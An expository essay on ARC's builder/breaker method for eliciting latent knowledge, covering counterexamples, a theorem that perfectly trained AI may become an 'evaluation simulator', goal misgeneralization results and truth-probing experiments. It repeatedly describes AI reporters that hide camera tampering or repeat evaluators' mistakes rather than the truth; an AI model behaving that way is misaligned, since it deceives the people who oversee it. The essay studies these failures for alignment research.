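A breaker's story is evidence for the first conclusion only. Even that needs care, because in the baseline round the breaker showed that a human simulator would fit the training data, but not that gradient descent would find one. The story refuted the builder's argument because all the builder's reasons for expecting honesty also held in a world where the reporter was dishonest. If a builder had instead proposed a plan that relied on training to produce a human simulator, the breaker could have beaten it with a story about a direct translator, so neither story is a forecast of which reporter training would produce.

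Some counterexamples depend on an explicit condition. The Alignment Research Center argued that if the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, then the reporter that chooses at random among the stories that fit the video is also simpler and faster than the direct translator. This counterexample defeats a whole category of proposals, but only in worlds that meet the condition, and nobody knew how common those worlds were.

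The breaker can't conclude from a long list of wins that every strategy fails. Each strategy might fail in a different case, so a builder who knew what kind of predictor they had could still choose a strategy that worked. A single case in which every strategy failed would be a stronger result, and ARC hoped to find one if it couldn't find a solution.

*Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?*, a pseudonymous response to ARC's problem, gives a small example of such a case. An AI can see whether something that looks like a diamond is present and whether it is a fake. The people who label the training data can see only the first. A real diamond and a fake therefore get the same label, so no choice of labels can reward the AI for telling them apart. This argument covers every way of labelling the data but not penalties on the AI's workings, because the example assumes that nobody can see those.

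### The simplex method

The simplex method shows how much these conclusions can differ. George Dantzig devised it in 1947 for linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity, such as a factory's profit, within limits on things like labour and steel. Because the profit and the limits are all linear, the allowed combinations form a solid with flat sides, and the best value is at one of its corners. The method starts at one corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better.

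In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a family of distorted cubes on which the simplex method, using Dantzig's rule for choosing the next edge, visits every corner. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so the method takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. In 50 dimensions that is about 10¹⁵ steps, or roughly 36 years at a million steps a second. People kept using the method, though, and on the problems they wanted to solve it usually took only a few times as many steps as there were constraints, perhaps 150 steps for 50 constraints.

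Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation in 2001 called smoothed analysis. They let an adversary choose any problem, then added a small random error to its numbers. For one version of the simplex method, they proved that the expected running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/σ, where σ is the size of the error. Slow cases exist, but small random changes to their numbers usually make them fast to solve.

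Klee and Minty also did not show that linear programming is hard for every algorithm. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another algorithm, the ellipsoid method, always solves linear programs in polynomial time. In practice it was usually much slower than the simplex method, despite its better worst-case guarantee.

Human simulators could be like Klee and Minty's cubes, possible but rare in practice, though the comparison gives little reason to expect this. People trusted the simplex method because they had decades of experience with it, and in 2021 nobody had comparable experience with reporters for predictors that knew more than their labellers. Klee and Minty also had an exact example on which anyone could run the method and count the steps, while most of ARC's counterexamples are less definite.

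Smoothed analysis suggests checking whether a small change to the breaker's case would rescue the strategy. It would not rescue the complexity penalty. In the earlier illustration, the penalty favours the human simulator for all patterns of more than 2,000 cells, so changing a few cells makes no difference. The reporter that memorises its predictor is more fragile. It won when the predictor took 12 units to describe, but could lose if irregular details raised that to a little over 30. A random disturbance is also the wrong model for some parts of the vault, because the search over plans chooses among situations after the reporter has been trained and can select for whatever weaknesses remain.

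### What is a failed search worth?

Suppose a builder proposes a strategy that nobody can break. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one. Call that chance d, and suppose people initially thought the strategy 90 per cent likely to be flawed. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a flaw is

0.9(1 − d) / (0.9(1 − d) + 0.1)

If d, the chance that a breaker finds an existing flaw, is 10 per cent, a failed search lowers the probability of a flaw only from 90 to 89 per cent. If d is 50 per cent, the probability falls to 82 per cent, and if d is 99 per cent, it falls to about 8 per cent. If ten independent breakers each had a 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw and all failed, the probability would fall below 1 per cent. Ten breakers who all overlook the same things would lower it only to 82 per cent, the same as one breaker.

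Nobody can determine d by examining the strategy alone. In an essay on using AI to automate alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work directly and evaluating the process that produced it. An unbroken strategy needs both kinds of evaluation. Someone deciding whether to trust it would want to know who tried to break it, for how long, and whether they had found subtle flaws in other strategies.

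Repeated play can also make a search less informative. *Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?* warns that researchers who keep changing the loss function and discarding any AI that appears to misbehave are selecting for an AI that doesn't get discarded. The same can happen on paper. A builder who revises a strategy until it escapes every known counterexample may end up with a strategy whose flaw isn't on the list, so a newcomer's failure to break the finished strategy is better evidence that it works than its escape from the known counterexamples.

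A comment under *My research methodology* compares the game to a technique that computer scientists use to write and check programs. An algorithm proposes a solution, looks for a case that defeats it, adds the case to a list, and proposes a new solution that handles everything on the list. The algorithm can sometimes establish that no defeating case remains, whereas a human breaker can only report that they haven't thought of one.

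Christiano is optimistic partly because he believes such searches tend to settle the matter, even when builders fail. He says that in theoretical computer science and mathematics it is surprisingly often possible either to solve a problem or to get a clear picture of why nobody can. He admits that worst-case alignment could be as hard as P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. But he notes that even there, researchers have learned a good deal about why their proof techniques don't work.

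### How low is the bar for a story?

All of this assumes that the breaker's case is plausible, which is the part of the method most open to dispute. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he could tell when a failure story was compelling enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied in the comments on *My research methodology* that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, "so I have a pretty low bar".

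He described to Filan what such a story usually contains. He writes a few lines of simplified code that a neural network might be executing, often with question marks where he thinks someone could fill in the details. He adds a simple world in which that code would do well and an assumption about gradient descent consistent with what people know about it, such as that it could find the simplest program with a given loss. Then he tries to reduce the story to the fewest conditions that still lead to disaster.

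He is "pretty lax" about realism because he hopes to find an algorithm with no counterexamples, even far-fetched ones. If a simple algorithm like that exists, studying simple cases should be a quick way to find it. One comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* makes the related point that assuming the worst is often far easier than reasoning about realistic cases, and that the only simpler assumption is that the problem never comes up.

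The low bar wastes effort if no such algorithm exists. A builder who drops a strategy after every far-fetched counterexample may discard one that would have worked in practice, then spend years on elaborate repairs for an unlikely danger. The rules don't prevent this, though the builder can return to a discarded strategy once the assumptions behind its defeat look doubtful.

Christiano says in *My research methodology* that he included his story about an AI that simulates the world atom by atom partly to show how far he was willing to stretch "plausible". He had to repair the story because the computer would have been simulating itself. Stories tend to feel stranger as they become more concrete, and he accepts this until one contradicts an assumption about reality that a builder might want to rely on. He then wants someone to state the assumption and explain exactly how it prevents the failure.

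The difficulty seems never to have depended on the atoms, so the contradiction was in a detail and correcting it made the counterexample stronger. The story only needs a model that predicts the camera's data without using human concepts, and the repaired version keeps that. The repair could instead show that a determined breaker can always patch a story, in which case finding a contradiction settles very little. Choosing between these readings required someone to judge which part of the story mattered.

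Shah's main doubt was about this kind of judgement. He offered a story that could be told against any algorithm. The designers fail to consider some circumstance C, so the model learns a rule of thumb that works everywhere else, and then C happens. One could surely fill in the details without contradicting anything known.

Christiano agreed that he starts from something like this, but said he then asks what about the rule and C makes the AI kill people. He makes the story more concrete in one direction after another, and drops it if the details contradict each other. He can't specify all billion parameters, so after a limited number of attempts he decides that the story is plausible enough. He acknowledged that this takes discretion. Shah didn't think this made the method bad, but he didn't think he could apply it himself.

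### Five levels of caution

Another commenter on *My research methodology* tried to pin the standard down by placing it on a scale:

| Level | When researchers are satisfied with a strategy |
|---|---|
| Naive | They can tell a story about how it works |
| Typical case | They have tried hard to think of failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst case | They have tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure |
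| Ordinary paranoia | They have tried hard and can't think of any logically and physically possible failure |
| Security mindset | They also have an explicit argument that it won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

The commenter placed Christiano at the "worst case" level, then pointed out that the level's position depends on what "plausible" means. The level becomes ordinary paranoia if "plausible" means little more than "possible", and moves closer to the typical case if it means something like "fairly likely".

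Christiano accepted that failure stories fall on a spectrum of plausibility, and he didn't think anyone needed to draw a line on it. He was content for the most plausible remaining failure to become less and less plausible until it was obviously not going to happen. This is a reasonable way to direct research, because the players only have to compare stories with each other. It helps less when someone is deciding whether to use an AI system, because they have to know whether the remaining story is improbable enough to ignore.

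ARC does exclude some stories, such as the one in which the reporter says "banana" in 2022. Christiano is also willing to exclude stories about models too weak to speak a natural language or to understand roughly what people want. But these are separate rulings that nobody has derived from a definition. ARC acknowledged this during the 2022 contest, telling entrants that the rules of the game "aren't fully precise" and that it would award prizes at its own discretion.

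### Real networks are not Bayes nets

Many people who hear one of these stories object that no neural network works like that. Christiano agrees, and told Filan that basically every example anyone can describe in a few words is a very unrealistic account of how a deep neural network works.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano defends the focus on simple cases by arguing that complicated reasoning will probably include steps that resemble simple kinds of reasoning, such as logical deduction or updating probabilities on evidence. He also hadn't seen any proposal for aligning AI that worked because the model was complicated. If a strategy handled all the simple cases but failed on messy ones, he would move on to the messy ones. ARC discussed a wider range of simple cases in an earlier draft, including a model that makes deductions in propositional logic, and as far as Christiano and his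 colleagues could tell, none of them changed the situation.

ARC allows that messiness could affect when a problem appears. In what it calls a caricature, a method that works for Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might work for a realistic AI of up to a trillion, because most of the realistic AI's parameters wouldn't belong to one unified model of the world. ARC sees this as only a delay, but for a company that wants to use a model with 100 billion parameters, it could decide whether the method works.

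Christiano's argument is weakest against strategies that need only one readable part of the model. He notes that a bigger, messier model is less likely to be understandable throughout, but more likely to contain some neurons that people can easily understand. If one of those neurons recorded whether the diamond was in the room, the owner could ignore the rest. The messiness would then have helped, and a test case with a tidy but alien Bayes net would have been misleadingly pessimistic. A breaker could still describe a network with no such neuron, so the strategy still fails in the worst case, but the counterexample is weaker evidence that it will fail in practice.

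Some of the disagreement is about what future AI will be like. Christiano told Filan that people more optimistic than him tend to expect AI systems to think quickly but in ways humans can follow, whereas he often considers systems that reason in very alien ways. A story about an alien predictor can't settle this, because the optimists don't deny that such a predictor is possible.

### Can the breaker wave away any solution?

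The respondent who simplified ARC's problem complains instead, in *Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?*, that researchers must at some point commit to defending against an AI built in a particular way, because otherwise they can "always handwave away any 'solution'". The respondent found it hard to tell from ARC's report which constraints were fixed, and had asked whether they could assume anything about the AI's architecture, or even that it ran on digital hardware.

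Within a round, the breaker must choose one test case and stick to it, and the builder can demand details. If the strategy works in that case, the builder wins the round, even if the strategy would fail in other cases. The builder can also propose an assumption about the world and argue for it. Christiano says in *My research methodology* that when all his algorithms look doomed, he sometimes adds an assumption and throws out the stories that violate it.

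Between rounds, however, the breaker can switch to a different kind of AI, and can keep doing so forever, because the builder's strategy has to work in every plausible case. The complaint is therefore correct that no number of won rounds amounts to a final victory, but it doesn't show that the breaker is cheating. The respondent suggests making narrower promises instead. Even if the general problem can't be solved, they think researchers could probably build alarms for particular architectures, to give people time to shut a system down. Such an alarm might be very useful, but its designers would have to rethink it each time the architecture changed.

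The freedom is more troubling when the breaker doesn't have to describe anything, as in the round about AI assistants, because the builder then has nothing to argue against.

### What does the model know?

Every counterexample also depends on the claim that the model knows better than the answer it gives, and ARC has no definition of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues say that, for now, human judgement ultimately decides whether the model knows better, which they call unsatisfying.

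One of their informal signs that a model knows something is that its output scores much better in the real world, where the reporter's answer is wrong, than it would have scored if that answer were right. Suppose a thief takes the diamond after tampering with the camera, the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond, and the reporter denies that anyone has tampered with the camera. If the camera had been working, it would have shown an empty room, and the forecast would have been badly wrong. The forecast's success depended on the tampering, which is good evidence that the predictor had taken it into account.

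This test is harder to apply to the diamond itself. If the false picture is perfect, the video looks the same whether or not the diamond is behind it, so the forecast would have scored just as well if the thief had failed. Evidence that the predictor knows the diamond is gone has to come from something else, such as a part of its computation that reliably tracks the diamond.

A builder may accept that all of ARC's signs of knowledge are present and still argue that the model didn't really know. ARC replies that nobody seriously doubts that the model knows better for the strategies it has examined, and that if players ever argue about this, the strategy will already be a big improvement. That is a good reason to begin without a definition of knowledge, but the lack of one makes the method least reliable towards the end, when a strategy has survived the obvious cases and people most want a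 verdict.

### When security proofs miss attacks

Christiano uses early cryptography as a precedent for working with informal stories. Wei Dai, known for his work in cryptography, asked in the comments on *My research methodology* why the comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic. Cryptographers have precise definitions and formal proofs, yet systems with proofs still get broken. Dai wondered what Christiano would do if researchers couldn't be very confident that their definitions, assumptions and proofs were right.

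Christiano replied that when a practical system fails, theorists could usually have described the attack beforehand, and that the main problem is that people don't give security enough priority. He thought that even a layperson with a theoretical background, such as himself, could quickly describe attacks that the security proof of almost any system didn't rule out. He suggested SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test, and guessed that someone already knew of a material weakness in its security proof.

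SSH provides an example. In 2002 Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre published a security analysis of its encryption, with proofs for several repaired versions. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson published an attack that those proofs did not cover. An SSH packet begins with its encrypted length. The attacker takes a block from someone else's encrypted traffic and sends it as the start of a new packet. The receiver decrypts the first four bytes, treats them as a length, and waits for that much data before checking whether the packet is genuine. The attacker sends one byte at a time and counts how many it takes before the connection closes, and can work out the four secret bytes from that count. Against a common version of the software, each attempt had about a one in 260,000 chance of succeeding.

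The proofs treated each packet as arriving whole, so an attacker in the model could not count bytes. The attack exploited this gap in the model, not a mistake in the proofs. An argument for an alignment strategy could have the same kind of gap if it was valid for every case the builder and breaker had considered, but none of those cases included some feature of real training.

Christiano could say that this supports him, because the breaker's job is to ask questions like what happens when a packet arrives in pieces, and anyone who asked that would have been close to finding the attack. But the gap may be easy to see only in hindsight. The proofs had been public for about seven years before the attack appeared, and many more people were looking for flaws in that field than in alignment in 2021.

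He also doubted that the two fields were alike, because cryptographers have to assume that an attacker exists, while alignment researchers are partly trying to avoid creating one. Before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, he would want, in addition to argument, proofs of whatever properties people could prove, tests on hostile inputs, and tests of models trained under conditions as unfavourable as the safety argument allowed.

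### Does the game correct its players?

Christiano and colleagues agree with sceptical machine-learning researchers that reliable progress is very hard without something like experimental verification or proof. They say the game plays a similar role for them and gives feedback strong enough for real progress. They also say they very rarely end up in a philosophical argument about whether a counterexample "really defeats a strategy", because they expect to be able to make any step precise.

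The published rounds partly support this. Anyone can check the contradiction in the atom-by-atom simulation and work through the Game of Life example line by line. Later rounds, such as the long dispute over the prizewinner's model for generating the predictor's state, were less clear-cut.

Carlsmith gives a reason to expect this. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text. Most science is less clear-cut, but researchers can run another experiment or check the mathematics, and experts often come to agree. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and futurism, people can only think and argue. He believes this gives some signal but considers its record fairly weak, because disagreements in these fields are widespread and long-lasting.

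Conceptual research, as Carlsmith uses the term, includes developing and criticising alignment approaches that nobody can yet test, which is almost exactly what the builder and breaker do. His examples include the early papers on debate and iterated amplification. Some such ideas became testable as models improved, but until then researchers had to judge them by argument.

The game gives its players better feedback than most philosophy does, because they must produce a specific case and can catch each other in contradictions. But it helps them much less in deciding whether the case matters. A mathematician can have a computer check a proof, and an experiment can produce a result that nobody in the lab wanted. When ARC's researchers decide that a story is plausible enough, they check that judgment against another person's intuition, often that of a colleague who has been thinking about the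 same stories for months.

This may be why people disagreed so much about where the game would lead. Christiano told Filan that he expected it to end with an algorithm for which nobody could tell a story of failure, and that he would pretty much know by the end of 2022 if the theory was going nowhere. He said others expected him to go in circles for years and then give up. By the end of 2022, ARC had neither found such an algorithm nor given up on theory, and the game had no rule for deciding whether ARC's move to anomaly detection was progress or more going in circles.

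Demski suggests in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that plans and objections are naturally very informal early in the game and very formal late in it. Most of ARC's rounds stayed close to the informal stage. In the late stage, a breaker would have to state a story's assumptions precisely enough that someone who found the story far-fetched could still check that the failure follows from them.

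## Can the counterexample be turned into a theorem?

In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues made the breaker's first counterexample this precise by proving that, under certain conditions, an AI trained on perfect feedback may still learn to say what its evaluator would believe. The proof takes only a few lines. Most of the work is in the definitions, which also contain most of what a critic could dispute.

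### The weather reporter

The proof uses causal influence diagrams, which, like Bayes nets, have nodes for variables and arrows for the dependencies between them. They also have nodes for an agent's decisions and for utility, the score that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means that the agent has the variable's value when it decides.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question Q and a report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and gives an answer D. The developers compare D with the report and set the utility U to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Sunshine, Y, affects the measurements but isn't in the report, so the AI has to infer it. The developers see only the same report, so their score can't depend directly on Y, and the diagram has no arrow from Y to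 U.

A variable is observable for people who have direct access to it when they make a decision, and latent for everyone else. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but observable for Johann Galle when he pointed a telescope at it in 1846. People can also have the same data as an AI but understand less of it, as when a drone's operator may receive every reading from its laser scanner but be unable to interpret any of them. For eliciting latent knowledge, the relevant variables are those that are latent for the person asking the question.

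The diagram also represents changes in the world. If the reports start coming from a hotter country, the average temperature might rise from 10 to 20 °C. This is a distributional shift, which replaces the rules for one or more variables and leaves the rest unchanged. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the best policy under every such shift. Suppose the wind gauge jams at "no wind" and the developers check answers against another weather station. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault will ignore the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements.

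### Honest and truthful answers

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most likely. In symbols, the answer y is honest if

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ

where o is what the agent observes and P_A stands for the probabilities in its own model of the world. If the agent gives sunshine a probability of 0.6 and rain and fog 0.2 each, the honest answer is "sunshine", even on a day that turns out to be foggy.

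Honest answers can be false because the agent lacks information or because its model is wrong. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both cases with football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, and when they make a mistake, he honestly repeats it. Another has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, so he honestly overrules a correct call.

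If the agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough, its honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the paper's authors, that any agent that does well under enough shifts must have learned an accurate causal model. That theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent's decision affects its score only directly, so it would not cover a reporter whose score depended on what the vault's owner did after hearing its answer.

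The result matters because developers can reward true answers, but they usually can't see what an agent believes and so can't reward honesty itself. ARC had also left it to human judgement whether a model knows better than its answer. Under the definition, it does if its own causal model makes a different answer more likely. Applying this to a real network would still require finding out what its causal model is.

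### A thousand snippets of code

Suppose an AI is trained to judge whether code snippets are correct, using an engineer's labels as feedback. The engineer labels 1,000 snippets, all correctly. Another 200 snippets, outside the training data, have flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. The AI could be an honest agent that can spot these flaws, or an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict. Friedl and colleagues call the second an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person. It is otherwise the same as ARC's human simulator.

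| Snippets | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in training | 1,000 right | 1,000 right |
| 200 that fool the engineer | 200 right | 0 right |
| The same 200, as the engineer would mark them | 0 "right" | 200 "right" |

Further tests by the same engineer wouldn't help, because the agents tie on snippets that the engineer understands, and the engineer would prefer the simulator on the others.

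Goal-environment ambiguity is the general name for this situation. Let S be the set of conditions available for training, and let Opt(U, σ) be the set of policies that are best for goal U under condition σ. The training environment is ambiguous between U and another goal U′ if

Opt(U, σ) = Opt(U′, σ) for every σ in S

Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may output any agent optimal for U throughout S. Suppose that the environment is ambiguous between U and U′, and that, under some condition σ\* outside S, every policy that is best for U′ scores very badly on U. Then the strategy may output an agent that pursues U′ under σ\*.

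The proof uses an agent that is optimal for U′ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U throughout S, so the strategy may output it. Under σ\*, its policy is optimal for U′ and therefore performs very badly on U.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. Write E for the answer the evaluator thinks is correct. Let U give a score of 1 for the answer that is most likely to be true, and let U′ give 1 whenever D = E. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the most likely truth and the most likely verdict are always the same:

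argmax_y P(Y = y | o) = argmax_y P(E = y | o)

Here argmax_y means the value of y with the highest probability. Both goals therefore reward the same policies. If the evaluator makes a mistake under some condition outside S, the goals reward different behavior there. A strategy that does not favor one robustly capable agent over another may then output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

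### When the labels contain mistakes

Theorem 5.1 shows that every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. With such an evaluator, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth on at least one question. An agent that is optimal for the training score has to give the most likely verdict on that question. Since a capable agent's beliefs are accurate, it doesn't believe the answer it gives.

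A random slip, such as pressing the wrong key, doesn't have this effect, because the most likely label is still the right one. But if the engineer approves 90 per cent of programs with a certain rounding error, the most likely label for those programs is "correct", and the best-scoring agent will give them that label.

The paper proves that dishonesty is certain, but by its definition a single dishonest answer makes an agent dishonest. If the engineer makes one predictable mistake in 1,000 labels, then under Theorem 5.1 a perfect scorer must copy that mistake, but it could still be honest about all 200 deceptive snippets. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that scores 999. Christiano and colleagues expected a strategy that preferred the direct translator on perfect data to tolerate a few wrong labels. The theorem doesn't contradict them, because such a strategy wouldn't be designed only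 to maximise the score.

### How much is already in the premise?

According to Theorem 5.2, training "may" produce the wrong agent, which is true whether this happens in every run or once in a million. The theorem also doesn't depend on how often the evaluator is wrong. If one snippet in 100 fooled the engineer, the simulator would still judge 99 per cent correctly. The paper requires the simulator to do "very" badly under some condition, but doesn't give a threshold.

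The "may" comes mostly from the premise of indifference. By the paper's definition, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, its algorithm may output either one. Suppose gradient descent always found the honest agent because of an unnoticed feature of the network's architecture. The strategy would still count as indifferent, and the theorem would still apply, although no run would produce a simulator. The theorem is therefore about what developers can guarantee, and doesn't estimate which agent they will get.

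If the strategy may output any agent with a perfect training score, the proof only has to show that one of those agents is dishonest. The evaluation simulator is such an agent almost by definition. Christiano and colleagues had made the same observation informally in the baseline round. It still isn't obvious which of the two reporters gradient descent would find.

In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues write more broadly that no feedback strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. This is right for a procedure that looks at finished agents and accepts any with a perfect score. But gradient descent may reach one agent much more easily than another with the same score. Someone who thinks honesty is easier to learn can accept the theorem and still deny that gradient descent is as likely to produce a dishonest agent as an honest one.

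The formal version is still useful because it shows exactly what such a person has to deny. A builder who wants a guarantee must either explain why training favors the honest agent or ensure that the evaluator is right in every situation the agent could face. Training until the agent is capable isn't enough either. The paper gives this as an example of a strategy that isn't indifferent, but it rules out only incapable agents, and an evaluation simulator is as capable as an honest agent.

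### Which rounds does the proof cover?

| Round of the game | What the theorems establish | What remains informal |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, correct labels | A dishonest agent can match every label | Whether training would find it |
| Easy questions, some wrong labels | A perfect scorer copies the predictable mistakes | What it does elsewhere |
| Labels from the person who tampered | An agent may simulate that person's judgement | Whether it could do so with limited computation |
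| Labels from people with AI assistants | An agent may simulate their judgement, if they still make mistakes outside training | Whether they would still make mistakes |
| People adopt the best model | Nothing about ontology mismatch | The whole counterexample |
| Penalties on the reporter's workings | Nothing, if the penalty favours one agent | Every counterexample to a penalty |

The theorem skips the steps in the middle rounds that ARC found hardest to argue. ARC had to explain how a bad reporter could match the tamperer's labels with a realistic amount of computation. Friedl and colleagues don't need to explain this because they assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world. ARC also had to explain why people with AI assistants would still make mistakes, whereas the theorem assumes that they would.

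The theorem leaves out ontology mismatch because its proof assumes that the agent and the developers share the same variables, and that each question refers clearly to one of them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without these assumptions it may be hard even to say what an honest answer is. This makes the result stronger in one way, since even an AI with entirely human concepts could turn out to be an evaluation simulator. But the mismatch was also ARC's main reason to think that training might favour the human simulator. If the predictor has a node that matches the human concept of the diamond, the direct translator only has to read that node, and a penalty on complexity would probably favour the translator. The theorem therefore covers the case where the builder has the best chance of breaking the indifference.

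Penalties on a reporter's workings are meant to favour the honest reporter. In reply, the breaker tries to show that a penalty fails to do this or even favours the wrong reporter, as in the argument about ever larger patterns in the Game of Life. The theorem can't replace these arguments, because they determine whether its premise holds.

### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

In the code example, the developers know how the world works but not which goal the agent has learned. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies the opposite case, where observers know the agent's goal but not its model of the world. It assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observers have watched it.

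In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and it has learned how often patients end up healthy with each. Observers want to know which treatment it will choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models fit everything the observers have seen:

| Share of patients who end up healthy | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In the observed environment, by both models | 40% | 60% |
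| With the drug, by one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, by the other model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with one of these models would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the other would choose treatment 0. Watching an AI in the original environment for longer wouldn't show which model it has.

Bellot and colleagues work out how much the behaviour does reveal. For example, before anyone has watched the AI, the advantage it expects from treatment 1 over treatment 0, measured as the difference between the two shares, could be anything from −1 to 1. The observed behaviour narrows this to between −0.4 and 0.8. In other cases the range lies entirely on one side of zero, so observers can rule out a decision. They learn nothing if they know that something about the patients has changed but not how.

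They also consider an AI that has learned a goal of its own, which is closer to the problem of honesty. If observers assume nothing about how this goal relates to the intended one, the range is again −1 to 1. If they assume that the AI's own measure agrees at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient is healthy by the intended measure, the range narrows to between −0.64 and 0.82. Something similar might be possible for a reporter, but the builder would first need grounds for believing that the reporter's goal was close to honesty, and the reporter's training answers can't provide those grounds.

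### Searching for the cases that matter

A builder might try to remove the ambiguity by adding some of the deceptive snippets, correctly labelled, to the training data. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small number may not be enough. Real training stops short of the best possible score, and if the share of training cases that separate the two goals is no larger than this shortfall, an agent with the wrong goal can still pass. With five deceptive snippets added to the 1,000, an evaluation simulator gets 1,000 out of 1,005 right, or 99.5 per cent. A developer who accepts anything above 99 per cent would accept it.

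This result also shows only that failure is possible, but the researchers tested how often it happens in a simple game. A mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to run to the corner instead of to the cheese. With ordinary training, it learned to run to the corner unless about 10 per cent of the mazes had the cheese somewhere else.

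In their alternative method, an adversary keeps choosing the situations where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to keep even that regret low. Regret is the difference between the best possible score in a situation and the score the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary will pick those mazes. They proved that if training comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the agent's score will be within ε of the best possible under any mix of the available situations. In the corner game, every version of the method they tried worked when only 1 per cent of the original mazes had the cheese away from the corner.

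The proof assumes that training can include the situations that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct there. Both conditions are easy to meet in the maze, since the program tracks where the cheese is. An adversary might well find the 200 deceptive snippets too, but the engineer would mark them wrongly. The honest agent would then have the highest possible regret on those snippets and the evaluation simulator would have none, so the method would train the honesty away.

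### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

Theorem 5.2 treats feedback as a verdict to match. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask what developers could learn from the same feedback if they knew what the evaluator believed when giving it. They mention an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Developers who knew about this mistake could infer from the evaluators' praise that grasping is good, and wouldn't reward the hand for being in front of the ball.

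In their model, people value a course of events according to its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. If R(ω) is how much a person values feature ω, the value of a course of events ξ and the person's feedback on an observation o are

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) R(ω)  and  F(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) R(ω)

Both sums run over all the features. The number λ(ξ, ω) is how strongly a feature is really present, and ε(o, ω) is how strongly the evaluator believes it is. Developers who know ε can use the feedback to work out R, though some ambiguity may remain. For example, if no observation ever makes the evaluator believe that the hand has scratched the table, developers can't learn from the feedback how bad a scratch would be. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about all the observations are varied enough that their linear span includes every combination of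 features that can occur.

Such a method would stop an AI from earning credit for fooling people, and it uses the evaluator's mistakes instead of requiring that there be none. But the developers also have to know λ, which translates what really happened into human terms, even when no person could work that out. The direct translator does this in the vault. Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to know λ or ε exactly. They show that another set of features is enough if a linear map turns it into the human one in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs, and they suggest looking for such features inside large general-purpose models. A breaker would answer with a predictor whose features have no such map to human ones, which is the ontology mismatch that Friedl and colleagues set aside.

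## What have experiments on eliciting hidden knowledge found?

Lang and Forré's proposal depends on finding useful features inside large models. Since 2022, researchers have searched language models for features that track the truth. To have a ground truth, they have mostly asked questions whose answers people already know, so they need models that hide those answers. At first they misled models with bad prompts or trained them to give wrong answers. Later they trained models to keep secrets, and in 2026 they also used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to withhold facts.

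### Early probes

ARC's reporter would answer any question in ordinary language. Most early experiments used a much simpler tool, a linear probe, which only estimates whether a statement is true. It multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without any labels, so that it couldn't learn people's mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities the probe gives to these two statements, its loss is

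[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is large when the probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second is large when the probe gives neither statement a low probability. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

On ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for probes trained on correct labels. These averages exclude one of the six models because it had already trained on most of the question sets. When a prompt full of wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, the probe's accuracy didn't fall.

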